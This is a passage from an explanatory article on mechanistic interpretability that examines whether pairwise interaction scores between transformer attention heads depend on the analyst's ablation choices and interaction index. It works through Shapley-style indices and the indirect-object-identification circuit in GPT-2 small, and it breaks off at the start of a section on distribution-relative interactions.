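# Are interaction scores between transformer components unique, or artifacts of the chosen decomposition?

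## Components, ablation and what a pairwise interaction score measures

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. A higher logit means the model considers that token more likely to come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain these outputs by what happens inside the network. Its basic experiment is to disable a part, run the model again and compare the outputs. Disabling two parts at once often does more or less damage than the two separate damages added up, and this difference is called an interaction. Researchers use interactions to infer how parts work, since two parts that do the same job produce an interaction of the opposite sign from two parts that only work together. How far that interpretation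 holds depends on how much of the interaction comes from the model rather than from the way the analyst set up the experiment.

### Why separate effects do not add up

The components are mostly attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which all read from and add to a long vector of numbers that the model carries for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer works within one position. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream.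 Because components only add to the stream, at any depth it equals the embedding (the vector for the token and its position) plus the sum of everything the earlier layers added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits.

Elhage and colleagues describe the heads within a layer as independent and additive, which is right for how heads write to the residual stream. Interactions arise from everything that reads the stream afterwards. If each component always added the same vector on a given prompt, and the conversion to logits were linear, deleting head A would have the same effect on the logits whether or not head B was present.

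A later attention head is one such reader. It computes its attention weights with a softmax, which exponentiates a set of scores and rescales them to sum to one, and then multiplies the content at each position by its weight. So if one early head affects where the later head attends, and another affects the content it copies from there, their effects multiply. MLP neurons can also make the effects of two heads interact, because they have thresholds. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the amounts that two earlier heads contribute, each either 0 or 1. The neuron outputs 1 if both heads contribute 1, and 0 otherwise. Most real neurons use smoother functions, but these produce similar interactions.

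Layer normalisation is easier to overlook. Before each layer reads the stream, and once more before the logits, the model subtracts the mean of the vector x and divides by its overall size:

LN(x) = (x − x̄) / √( Σₖ (xₖ − x̄)² )

A learned linear map follows the normalisation. Suppose head A adds 3 units in the direction that favours the right answer, head B adds 4 units in a perpendicular direction, the residual stream holds nothing else, and the mean is zero. With B ablated, the normalised component in the answer's direction is 3/3 = 1. With B present, the vector has length 5, so that component is 3/5 = 0.6. B adds nothing in the answer's direction but reduces A's contribution by 40%.

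This happens in trained models too. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports an ablation of head L11H10 (layer 11, head 10, counting from zero) in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Only the final layer norm comes after that head, because the last attention layer and the last MLP read the residual stream in parallel. Even so, a change in the layer norm's scaling factor restored part of the lost effect. The researchers picked this head as a clear illustration, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but not how large it usually is. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a general theorem that a component does not interact with the rest of the model if the map from stream to output is affine (linear plus a constant) over the range the experiment covers. Where the map curves, the size of the interaction is limited by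 the curvature and by how far the experiment moves the component and its surroundings.

### Ablation and the value function

Ablating a component means replacing its activation, the vector it adds on a given prompt, so that the component no longer carries its normal information. The replacement can be zeros, an average activation, or the component's activation on another prompt.

Researchers call the last option activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions, noising and denoising. Suppose the normal prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the altered one is "The Louvre is in". In noising, researchers run the model on the Colosseum prompt and insert activations from the Louvre prompt to find out which of them break the answer "Rome". This tests which activations are necessary for the answer. In denoising, they run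 the model on the Louvre prompt and insert Colosseum activations to find out which are sufficient to bring "Rome" back. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric, and the pair difference, below, shows why.

The results of ablation experiments on a pool N of n candidate components can be written as a value function v. For any subset S of N, v(S) is the measured output when the researcher keeps the components in S and ablates the other candidates. So v(N) is the output of the intact model, and v(∅) is the output with the whole pool ablated. A kept component still computes its output from the residual stream it receives, rather than being frozen, so it may well behave differently when other components are ablated.

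The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is the payoff a group of players S can get by working together. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a model's input features, and the algebra is the same for attention heads.

### The pair difference

Choose two components i and j, and a context T, the set of other components kept during the test. The pair difference, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, write it, is

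Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The first term minus the third is what i contributes when j is present, and the second minus the fourth is what i contributes when j is absent. The pair difference is therefore how much j's presence changes i's contribution, and swapping i and j gives the same number. A positive value means synergy and a negative value means redundancy. If the output is 0 with neither component, 1 with either one alone and 2 with both, the effects add and the pair difference is 0.

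Two small cases, each with an empty context, show the extremes:

| | neither kept | only i kept | only j kept | both kept | pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Synergy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |

The redundant pair is an OR gate, since either component is enough. Each contributes 1 alone, but together they contribute 1 rather than 2, so their interaction score is −1. The synergistic pair is an AND gate, so neither component contributes anything alone.

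Testing components one at a time can mislead when some are redundant. Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that removing either of two redundant components has little effect, which suggests that neither matters, but removing both has a large effect. They write that, contrary to a common assumption, the effect of removing one component often depends in practice on what happens to another, because heads share the residual stream, layer norm couples them, and later components compensate.

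The same table shows why noising and denoising disagree. When the pool contains only i and j, denoising i measures v({i}) − v(∅), and noising i measures v({i, j}) − v({j}). The denoising and noising effects are 1 and 0 for the OR gate, and 0 and 1 for the AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise find that denoising misses the inputs of an AND gate while noising misses the inputs of an OR gate. The pair difference is the noising effect minus the denoising effect.

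So far there has been only one context, the empty one. A third component k gives the pair i and j two contexts, one with k ablated and one with k kept. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of the three components are kept, and 0 otherwise. With k ablated, i and j form an AND gate and their pair difference is +1. With k kept, either i or j is enough to bring the total to two, so they form an OR gate and their pair difference is −1. Both values are correct for the same pair in the same network. In a pool of n components, every pair has 2ⁿ⁻² contexts. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of this literature uses, has 144 attention heads, so each pair of heads has about 5.6 × 10⁴² contexts.

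### The Shapley value

For single components the problem of many contexts has a famous solution. The contribution of i in context T, v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T), also varies with T. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a particular average of it:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ], summed over all T ⊆ N that do not contain i

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of T come before i when the n components are added one by one in random order. The Shapley value is therefore i's average contribution when it is added.

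Other averages are conceivable. The attraction of this one is that four modest requirements leave no alternative to it:

- Linearity: scores of a weighted sum of value functions are the same weighted sum of the scores, φᵢ(αv + βw) = αφᵢ(v) + βφᵢ(w).
- Symmetry: interchangeable components get equal scores. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Dummy: a component that never changes anything gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
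- Efficiency: the scores share out the whole effect, Σᵢ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅).

Shapley needed only three axioms, listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, because his version of efficiency already covers dummy players.

The proof starts with the value function that is 1 if all of a non-empty set R is kept and 0 otherwise. Components outside R are dummies, so they score 0. Components inside R are interchangeable, so they have equal scores. Efficiency makes the scores sum to 1, so each component in R scores 1/|R|. Apart from the constant v(∅), which affects no score, every value function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of these functions. The weight m(R) is the dividend of R, the part of v that belongs to R as a set and to none of its proper subsets. By linearity, φᵢ(v) is the sum of m(R)/|R| over all sets R that contain i.

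In the OR gate, i contributes 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 1/2. In the AND gate, it contributes 0 if first and 1 if second, so its Shapley value is again 1/2. The scores for j are the same. A researcher with only Shapley values could not tell two components that can replace each other from two that are both needed, which is a good reason to want a score for pairs. But Tsai and colleagues point out that the four axioms that guarantee a unique score for single components no longer determine a single rule when restated for interactions.

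### The test case: indirect object identification

Most of the evidence on interactions between heads comes from one task in one model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Performance is usually measured by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated prompts, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the incorrect one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

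A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role, in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | At the token after the first "John", add the information that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and mark the name as a repeat |
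| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Mark the repeat by another route, which relies on the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Carry that mark to the end of the sentence and lower the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their logits |
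| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute to the right name mainly when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers unexpectedly. When they ablated all three name movers, the heads that most directly produce the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They suspected that this backup behavior came from training with dropout, which disables random parts of a network at each step and so favors spare capacity, but they did not test this.

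"Interpretability in the Wild" also uses a value function, though not under that name. Its F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside a set C is ablated. When C is the paper's 26 heads, F(C) is 87% of the full model's logit difference. The paper ablates a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name is repeated.

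Vaidyanathan and colleagues later measured some of the interactions on 1,000 prompt pairs, replacing activations with those from individual three-name sentences rather than with averages. Their score for two components has the opposite sign to the pair difference, so the pair figures here have their signs reversed. Ablating the backup head L10H2 in the otherwise intact model lowers the logit difference by 0.05. Ablating it after the name movers have been ablated lowers the logit difference by 0.31. The pair difference between L10H2 and the name movers, taken as one unit, is therefore 0.05 − 0.31 = −0.26, which indicates redundancy. By contrast, the S-inhibition heads show synergy with the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads that supply them, with pair differences from +0.004 to +0.503 across all 36 pairs.

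The group names predict the scores poorly, though. L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10 are classed as backups, but their interactions with the name movers are at most 0.02 in magnitude.

A single head can also interact strongly with the rest of the model. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted the normal activation of L9H9, a name mover, into a run on the three-name sentence (denoising), the logit difference rose by 2.575. When they removed that activation from a normal run (noising), the logit difference fell by 0.294. The interaction of L9H9 with the rest of the model is the second number minus the first, or −2.281. L9H9 ranks as the most important head in the network by denoising but twelfth by noising.

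Vaidyanathan and colleagues call IOI the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviour in a model, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, about one in five of those tested. But GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards and its heads fall into unusually tidy groups, so findings about pair scores on IOI may not hold in a larger model whose computation is more spread out.

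### What the analyst chooses

Behind the −0.26 for L10H2 stand several decisions that someone had to make before the model ran at all.

One choice that affects an interaction score is what counts as a component. Wang and colleagues ablated heads at particular token positions and did not ablate the MLP layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated each head at all positions at once and treated the three name movers as a single unit. Others work with whole layers or single neurons. Changing the pool of components changes the value function, and some pairs exist in one pool but not in another.

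Ablation also requires choosing a value to replace the component's activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists zeros, dataset means and activations from other prompts as values in use, and notes the objection that zeros and means push the model into states it would never reach by itself.

The analyst must also choose which output to measure. The logit difference is common, but probability and accuracy are also options, and both are nonlinear in the logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

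Finally, the −0.26 applies only to the context in which every other head is kept. Getting one score per pair that accounts for all contexts requires a rule for combining the scores from each context. Such a rule is called an interaction index, and there are several.

Once these choices are fixed, anyone who repeats the procedure gets the same interaction score. Every score is unique in this weak sense, even a badly designed one. It is harder to establish which conclusions hold when the choices change, such as that two heads are redundant, that one pair interacts more strongly than another, or that some pair does not interact at all. A conclusion that holds under every choice a competent analyst could defend is a fact about the model. If the sign of the score flips when ablated outputs are set to their averages instead of zero, or when a third head is removed from the context, the result is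 still real, but it is a fact about the model under that procedure, and the procedure has to be part of the claim.

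## The case that axioms single out one interaction index

The interaction index is the one choice behind a pair score that a theorem might settle. The choices of what to ablate, what to replace it with and which output to measure all depend on what a researcher wants to find out. Once the value function v is fixed, the index combines a pair's differences from all contexts into one number. How to combine them is a purely mathematical problem, and Shapley solved the corresponding problem for single components.

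Four axioms fix the Shapley value, so nobody has to defend its weights directly, and a critic must say which axiom is wrong. Agreeing on similar axioms for pairs in advance would prevent a researcher who hopes to find synergy between two heads from looking at the pair differences first and then picking an average that shows it.

Even if axioms singled out one interaction index, they would show at most that each pair of components has one correct score for a given value function v. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, note that methods satisfying the same axioms can still contradict each other in practice, even when the axioms supposedly define a single method. Different ways of removing a component give different value functions, each with its own unique Shapley values.

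### Where Shapley's proof stops working

To score pairs, the analyst fixes a maximum order, the size of the largest set that gets a score. The ordinary Shapley value has maximum order one. At maximum order two, every component and every pair gets a score. Linearity carries over unchanged, and symmetry now means that renaming the components only renames the scores. The dummy axiom also gives 0 to every pair that contains a dummy, and efficiency makes the scores of all components and pairs together sum to v(N) − v(∅).

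Now take a three-way AND, a pool of three components whose output is 1 if the analyst keeps all three and 0 otherwise. Shapley's proof builds every value function out of ANDs like this one. At maximum order one, symmetry makes the three scores equal and efficiency makes each of them 1/3. At maximum order two, symmetry gives the components a common score a and the pairs a common score b, and efficiency adds only

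3a + 3b = 1

Solutions to this equation include putting everything on the components (a = 1/3, b = 0), putting everything on the pairs (a = 0, b = 1/3), and setting a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

The four axioms are far from enough to single out one interaction index. A rule that gives each component its Shapley value and each pair a score of zero satisfies all four for every value function, so the axioms are compatible with the view that no two components ever interact. A unique index therefore requires a further condition. Researchers have proposed several, and *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023), which compares the resulting indices, calls the definition of a unique one "an open research question".

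### Three ways to complete the axioms

The oldest index goes back to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who defined it for pairs in 1972. Two other researchers rediscovered it twenty years later, according to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. It got its axioms from Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, who combined linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom with a recursive axiom. For a pair, the recursive axiom sets the interaction of i and j equal to the Shapley value of i when j is always kept, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always ablated. Both Shapley values are unique, so their difference is too. The result is the Shapley interaction index:

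I(i, j) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T)

Here and in the formulas below, the sum runs over all contexts T that contain neither i nor j. Each context's weight is the probability of drawing it if we first pick how many other components to keep, with every number from 0 to n − 2 equally likely, and then pick a random context of that size.

In the three-way AND, when j is always kept, the output is a two-way AND of i and the third component, so i has a Shapley value of 1/2. That value falls to 0 when j is always ablated, and the pair score is the difference, 1/2.

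The same recursion can start from the Banzhaf value, a rival of the Shapley value that takes the plain average of a component's contributions over all contexts. This gives the Banzhaf interaction index, the plain average of the pair differences:

B(i, j) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻²) · Σ Δᵢⱼ(T)

Neither index is efficient in the extended sense. The Shapley values of the single components already add up to v(N) − v(∅), so any pair scores are added to a total that is already complete.

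Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep efficiency and drop the recursive axiom. Their extra condition, the interaction distribution axiom, concerns an AND over some set R: a smaller set inside R scores 0 unless its size equals the maximum order. At maximum order two, the single components of a three-way AND therefore get nothing. That is a = 0 in the equation above, and b = 1/3 follows. For a general v, component i scores v({i}) − v(∅), and the pair score is

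ST(i, j) = (2/n) · Σ Δᵢⱼ(T) / C(n − 1, |T|)

where C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n − 1. One can also picture the components arriving in random order, with the analyst taking the pair difference in the context of everything that arrived before both i and j. The name comes from the Taylor series in calculus. The scores below the maximum order are derivatives at the empty set, and the scores at the maximum order are the remainder.

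Tsai and colleagues, whose index is called Faith-Shap, start from another property of the Shapley value. Suppose an analyst wants to predict v(S) by adding up one number for each component in S. No choice of numbers is exact for every S in general, but the Shapley values give the smallest weighted squared error among those that are exact for the empty set and the full pool. Tsai and colleagues add a number for each pair and minimise

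Σ μ(S) · [ v(S) − (sum of the scores of all components and pairs inside S) ]²

over all S, with a weight μ(S) proportional to (n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ). The fit must again be exact for the empty set and the full pool. They prove that only one index is a best fit of this kind, for any admissible weighting, and also satisfies the four extended axioms. Its pair score at maximum order two is

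F(i, j) = Σ [ 6 (|T| + 1)! (n − |T| − 1)! / (n + 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T)

For the three-way AND, the six sets of size one or two all have the same weight and a true output of 0. If each component scores a and each pair scores b, the predicted output is a for a single component and 2a + b for a pair. Since b = 1/3 − a, the total squared error is 3a² + 3(a + 1/3)², which is smallest at a = −1/6. Each pair therefore scores 1/2, and each component scores −1/6 even though adding a component never lowers the output.

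### One AND gate, four answers

Two further pair scores belong in the comparison. One is the dividend, the part of v that belongs to the pair and to nothing smaller:

m(i, j) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

This is the pair difference in the empty context. The other is the pair difference with every other component kept, the usual setting in ablation studies. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, show that this second difference equals the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain both i and j. In the three-way AND, only the triple has a non-zero dividend, which is 1, so the pair scores 0 in the empty context and 1 with the third component kept.

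| Rule | Each component | Each pair | Sum of the six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order two | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9/4 |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order two | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| All other components kept | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Efficiency requires the scores to sum to v(N) − v(∅) = 1, so at this order only Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are efficient. The dividends also sum to 1 once the triple is included. They satisfy a stronger condition than efficiency, since v(S) equals the sum of the dividends inside S for every S, not only for the full pool. The Shapley interaction index is still not efficient with the triple included, because it gives the triple another 1, bringing the total to 7/2.

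Each of the pair scores is defensible. A score of 0 is reasonable because no two of the three components achieve anything by themselves, and a score of 1 is reasonable because any two form an AND gate once the third is in place. The values in between are compromises between these two facts.

The scores also depend on the maximum order. At maximum order one, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both reduce to the Shapley value, and each component scores 1/3. At maximum order three, they both equal the dividends: 0 for each component, 0 for each pair and 1 for the triple. Raising the maximum order from two to three therefore drops the pair score from 1/3 or 1/2 to 0, although the network and the measurements are the same. The Shapley interaction index gives the pair 1/2 regardless of the maximum order. Tsai and colleagues count the dependence as an advantage, and efficiency makes it unavoidable, since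 a fixed total has to be divided among however many scores the analyst allows. But a Faith-Shap or Shapley-Taylor score is incomplete unless its maximum order is reported with it.

With only two components in the pool, every rule in the table gives the pair the same score, v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), because the empty context is the only one and gets all the weight. The AND gate scores +1 and the OR gate −1. Pair scores can differ between indices only when there are three or more components, but single scores can differ even with two. Each component of the AND gate gets 1/2 as its Shapley value and 0 under Shapley-Taylor.

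### Which extra condition is the natural one?

Dhamdhere and colleagues mainly object that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. Suppose each of three components adds 1 by itself and all three together add a further c. It is natural to read this as an interaction of size c to divide among three pairs, and Shapley-Taylor gives each pair c/3. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2. The inflation grows with the number of components that must act together. When an output needs all n components at once, the pair scores sum to n/2 times that output, so if some output needed all 26 of the IOI heads, they would sum to 13 times that output.

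One repair is to subtract half of every pair score from the Shapley values of the two components involved, which restores efficiency. Fumagalli and colleagues describe a version for higher orders, called n-Shapley values. Dhamdhere and colleagues reject the repair because the component scores can turn negative. In their example, each component scores 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6, which is below zero once c exceeds 6, even though the component adds 1 by itself. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but with that value the scores do not sum to the full output.) The same objection would also rule out Faith-Shap, because both methods give each component −1/6 and each pair 1/2 on the plain three-way AND.

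A defender of the Shapley interaction index can also argue that the score is the amount by which j's presence changes i's Shapley value, not a share of anything. Three pairs can then each score 1/2 because of the same triple without contradiction. Grabisch and colleagues prove that the Shapley interaction scores of all sets together determine v completely, and they give the formulas for converting back, so the double counting doesn't destroy information. An analyst who reports only components and pairs loses this guarantee, but no index can compress 2ⁿ outputs into so few scores without losing information.

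Tsai and colleagues consider the recursive axiom less natural than Shapley's conditions because its main function is to secure uniqueness. Fujimoto and colleagues call it "tailor-made" and replace it with a condition about partnerships. A partnership is a set of components that have no effect until all of them are present. Such a set behaves like one component, so its interaction score should equal the Shapley value of the merged component. In the three-way AND, components 1 and 2 are a partnership. Merging them gives a two-way AND between the merged component and component 3, each with a Shapley value of 1/2. This equals the Shapley interaction score of components 1 and 2 in the original three-way AND.

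This argument is much better than the recursion. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent, given linearity, symmetry and a dummy axiom for partnerships. Shapley-Taylor's value of 1/3 fails the condition. Faith-Shap passes for three components but fails for a four-way AND, where it gives a pair 3/10 while the merged component has a Shapley value of 1/3. A supporter of Shapley-Taylor can still deny that interaction within a pair and the value of a merged component are the same quantity.

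Tsai and colleagues argue that Shapley-Taylor gives too little weight to lower-order effects. At maximum order two, a component's score is v({i}) − v(∅), its effect when everything else is ablated. This is a strange way to score transformer components, because few heads do anything recognisable when all the others are off. They illustrate the problem with 11 people who work on a task. Fewer than two people achieve nothing, while a group of s ≥ 2 achieves s minus a penalty of 0.1 for every pair in the group. They would expect a score near 1 for each person and near −0.1 for each pair. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, which indicates synergy even though people mostly get in each other's way. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair exactly 0, and the Banzhaf index gives about −0.11.

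Dhamdhere and colleagues accept the mixing at the top order so that each Shapley-Taylor score below it reflects only interactions of its own size. Raising the maximum order leaves less to mix. The example also favours Faith-Shap less than it seems to, because a person working alone achieves 0, so 0.95 is badly wrong for groups of one, as Tsai and colleagues acknowledge. They would reply that a summary limited to components and pairs has to be wrong somewhere, and that least squares at least keeps the total error small. In the three-way AND, the total squared error is 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor.

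The best approximation depends on how errors on different subsets are weighted. Faith-Shap's weights μ(S) follow from requiring efficiency. With equal weights for all subsets, the best fit is a different index, Faith-Banzhaf, whose pair scores at maximum order two equal the Banzhaf interaction index. Weighting the subsets is much like choosing how often each one occurs, and functional ANOVA makes that choice part of the definition of an interaction. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) shows that the Shapley interaction index can also be obtained by best approximation, solving one weighted least squares problem for each order in turn.

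Faith-Shap also once took fewer model runs to estimate. On a sentiment classifier with 15-word inputs, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 runs to estimate it to a given accuracy, compared with about 2,780 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. But they used a slow sampling method for the other two indices, and later estimators work for the whole family.

Each index is unique given its own extra condition, but none of these conditions has the standing of Shapley's original four axioms. The partnership condition probably comes closest, but the index it singles out does not satisfy efficiency for pairs, the axiom that Dhamdhere and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues are least willing to give up.

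### What the indices have in common

The axioms achieve more than this stalemate suggests, because linearity, dummy and symmetry by themselves nearly determine the form of a pair score. By linearity, the score is a weighted sum of the 2ⁿ outputs, Σ α(S) v(S), plus at most nothing else. Choose a context T without i and j, and consider the value function that is 1 on T and on T ∪ {i} and 0 on every other set. Component i never changes its output, so the dummy axiom gives the pair a score of 0, and therefore

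α(T) + α(T ∪ {i}) = 0

Exchanging i and j gives α(T) + α(T ∪ {j}) = 0. The function that is 1 only on T ∪ {j} and T ∪ {i, j} gives α(T ∪ {j}) + α(T ∪ {i, j}) = 0. The four outputs therefore enter the score with equal weight and with the signs +, −, − and +, so their contribution is a multiple of the pair difference Δᵢⱼ(T). Symmetry makes the multiple depend only on the size of T. Every index that satisfies the three axioms is therefore a weighted sum of the same pair differences, and these indices can differ only in how much weight they give each context size.

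Two more requirements turn the sum into an average. The first is that i and j get a score of 1 when v is the AND of i and j and every other component is a dummy. The pair difference is 1 in every context in that case, so the weights must sum to one. The second is that a pair with synergy in every context never gets a negative score, which makes the weights non-negative. Fujimoto and colleagues prove a general version for sets of any size, using monotonicity conditions for the second requirement.

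The formulas above meet both requirements, since their weights are non-negative and sum to one. For Shapley-Taylor at maximum order two, for example, contexts of size t have a total weight of 2(n − 1 − t) / (n(n − 1)), which sums to 1 from t = 0 to t = n − 2. Tsai and colleagues prove the same for the top order of Faith-Shap.

If we keep each of the other components independently with probability x, the expected pair difference depends on x. Each index averages this expected difference over x, but they weight the values of x differently.

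| Pair score | Values of x | Weight of the empty context, three components | Weight of the context with the third kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order two | density 2(1 − x), favouring small x | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley interaction index | uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | always 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order two | density 6x(1 − x), favouring the middle | 1/2 | 1/2 |
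| All other components kept | always 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the three-way AND, the pair difference is 1 if the third component is kept and 0 if not, so its expected value is x and each pair score is the average x. Three of the indices tie at 1/2 only because the pool is small. In a four-way AND, the expected pair difference is x², and the scores differ, with 1/6 for Shapley-Taylor, 1/4 for Banzhaf, 3/10 for Faith-Shap and 1/3 for the Shapley interaction index.

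The puzzle of the 11 workers comes apart in the same way. Their pair difference is +1.9 if nobody else is present, because two people can start a task that neither could do alone. It is −1.1 if one other person is present, and −0.1 with two or more. The indices average these three numbers with different weights:

| Index | Nobody else (+1.9) | One other (−1.1) | Two or more (−0.1) | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
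| Shapley-Taylor | 18.2% | 16.4% | 65.5% | +0.10 |
| Shapley | 10.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 4.5% | 8.2% | 87.3% | −0.09 |
| Banzhaf | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98.0% | −0.11 |

Each of these pair scores is an average of the pair difference across contexts, so it lies between the smallest and largest of those differences. If the difference is the same in every context, all the indices give the same score. If it is never negative, no index gives a negative score, and if it is always positive, every index gives a positive score.

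Redundancy among three components shows how useful the guarantee is. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce the output, as with heads that back each other up. The pair difference for any two of them is −1 when the third is ablated and 0 when it is kept. The dividend is −1, Shapley-Taylor gives −2/3, the other three indices give −1/2, and the test with everything else kept gives 0. None of these scores is positive, so none wrongly indicates synergy. But the test with everything else kept, which is the most common experimental setting, fails to detect the redundancy, just as the dividend fails to detect the three-way AND.

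The guarantee fails when the sign varies, for example when any two of three components are enough to produce the output. Shapley-Taylor averages the pair differences of +1 and −1 in this example to 1/3, while the Shapley interaction index, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap all give 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues find the Shapley interaction index's zero absurd for a function that is "all about interaction". That zero correctly averages two real and opposite effects, but it looks the same as no interaction, which is one reason *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports synergy and redundancy as separate numbers.

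For Faith-Shap, the restriction to maximum order two is essential. At maximum order three, its pair score in a four-way AND is −1/5, although no context has a negative pair difference, so it would be wrong in every context to read the minus sign as redundancy. The score is negative because the best-fitting triple scores are too high and the pair scores offset the excess.

The indices can rank interactions differently even when they agree on every sign. Suppose a pool has five components, where 1, 2 and 3 form an AND worth 1, and 4 and 5 form a separate AND worth 0.4. Every pair difference is zero or positive, so no index gives a negative score. The pair 4 and 5 scores 0.4 under every index, but the pair 1 and 2 scores 1/3 under Shapley-Taylor and 1/2 under the others, so Shapley-Taylor ranks 4 and 5 higher while the others rank 1 and 2 higher. Every index ranks one pair above another if the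 first pair's smallest pair difference exceeds the second's largest. They also agree if the first pair's average pair difference is higher at every context size, because the indices differ only in how they weight the sizes.

The bounds are also hard to establish in a real model. Most published head interactions, such as the −0.26 between L10H2 and the name movers, are measured in only one context, with every other head kept. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this context has 0.7% of the weight in the Shapley interaction index, about 0.03% in Faith-Shap, about 0.01% in Shapley-Taylor and practically none in Banzhaf. The measurement is therefore very weak evidence about any of the four scores unless the pair difference is stable across contexts. Sampling more contexts can show that the difference is unstable, but it can't prove that the sign never changes, because there are some 10⁴² contexts.

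Comparing indices now takes little compute. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) fits a simpler model to a sample of ablation results and computes up to ten indices from it. Earlier methods could compute at most four. If two of the averaging indices give a pair opposite signs, and the estimates are accurate, the pair must be synergistic in some contexts and redundant in others. The useful next step is to find out which contexts produce each effect.

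## The case that interactions are defined only relative to a distribution

The weights that an averaging index gives to contexts add up to one, so they form a probability distribution. Statisticians specify the distribution first, then define separate effects and interactions as averages over it. On their view, nobody can say how strongly two heads interact without first saying how often each head is on, or which activations it usually carries. The argument comes from regression modelling and starts from the fact that a function has no built-in division into separate effects and interactions.

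### Moving effects between terms

Suppose an analyst writes a function of two variables as

F(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)
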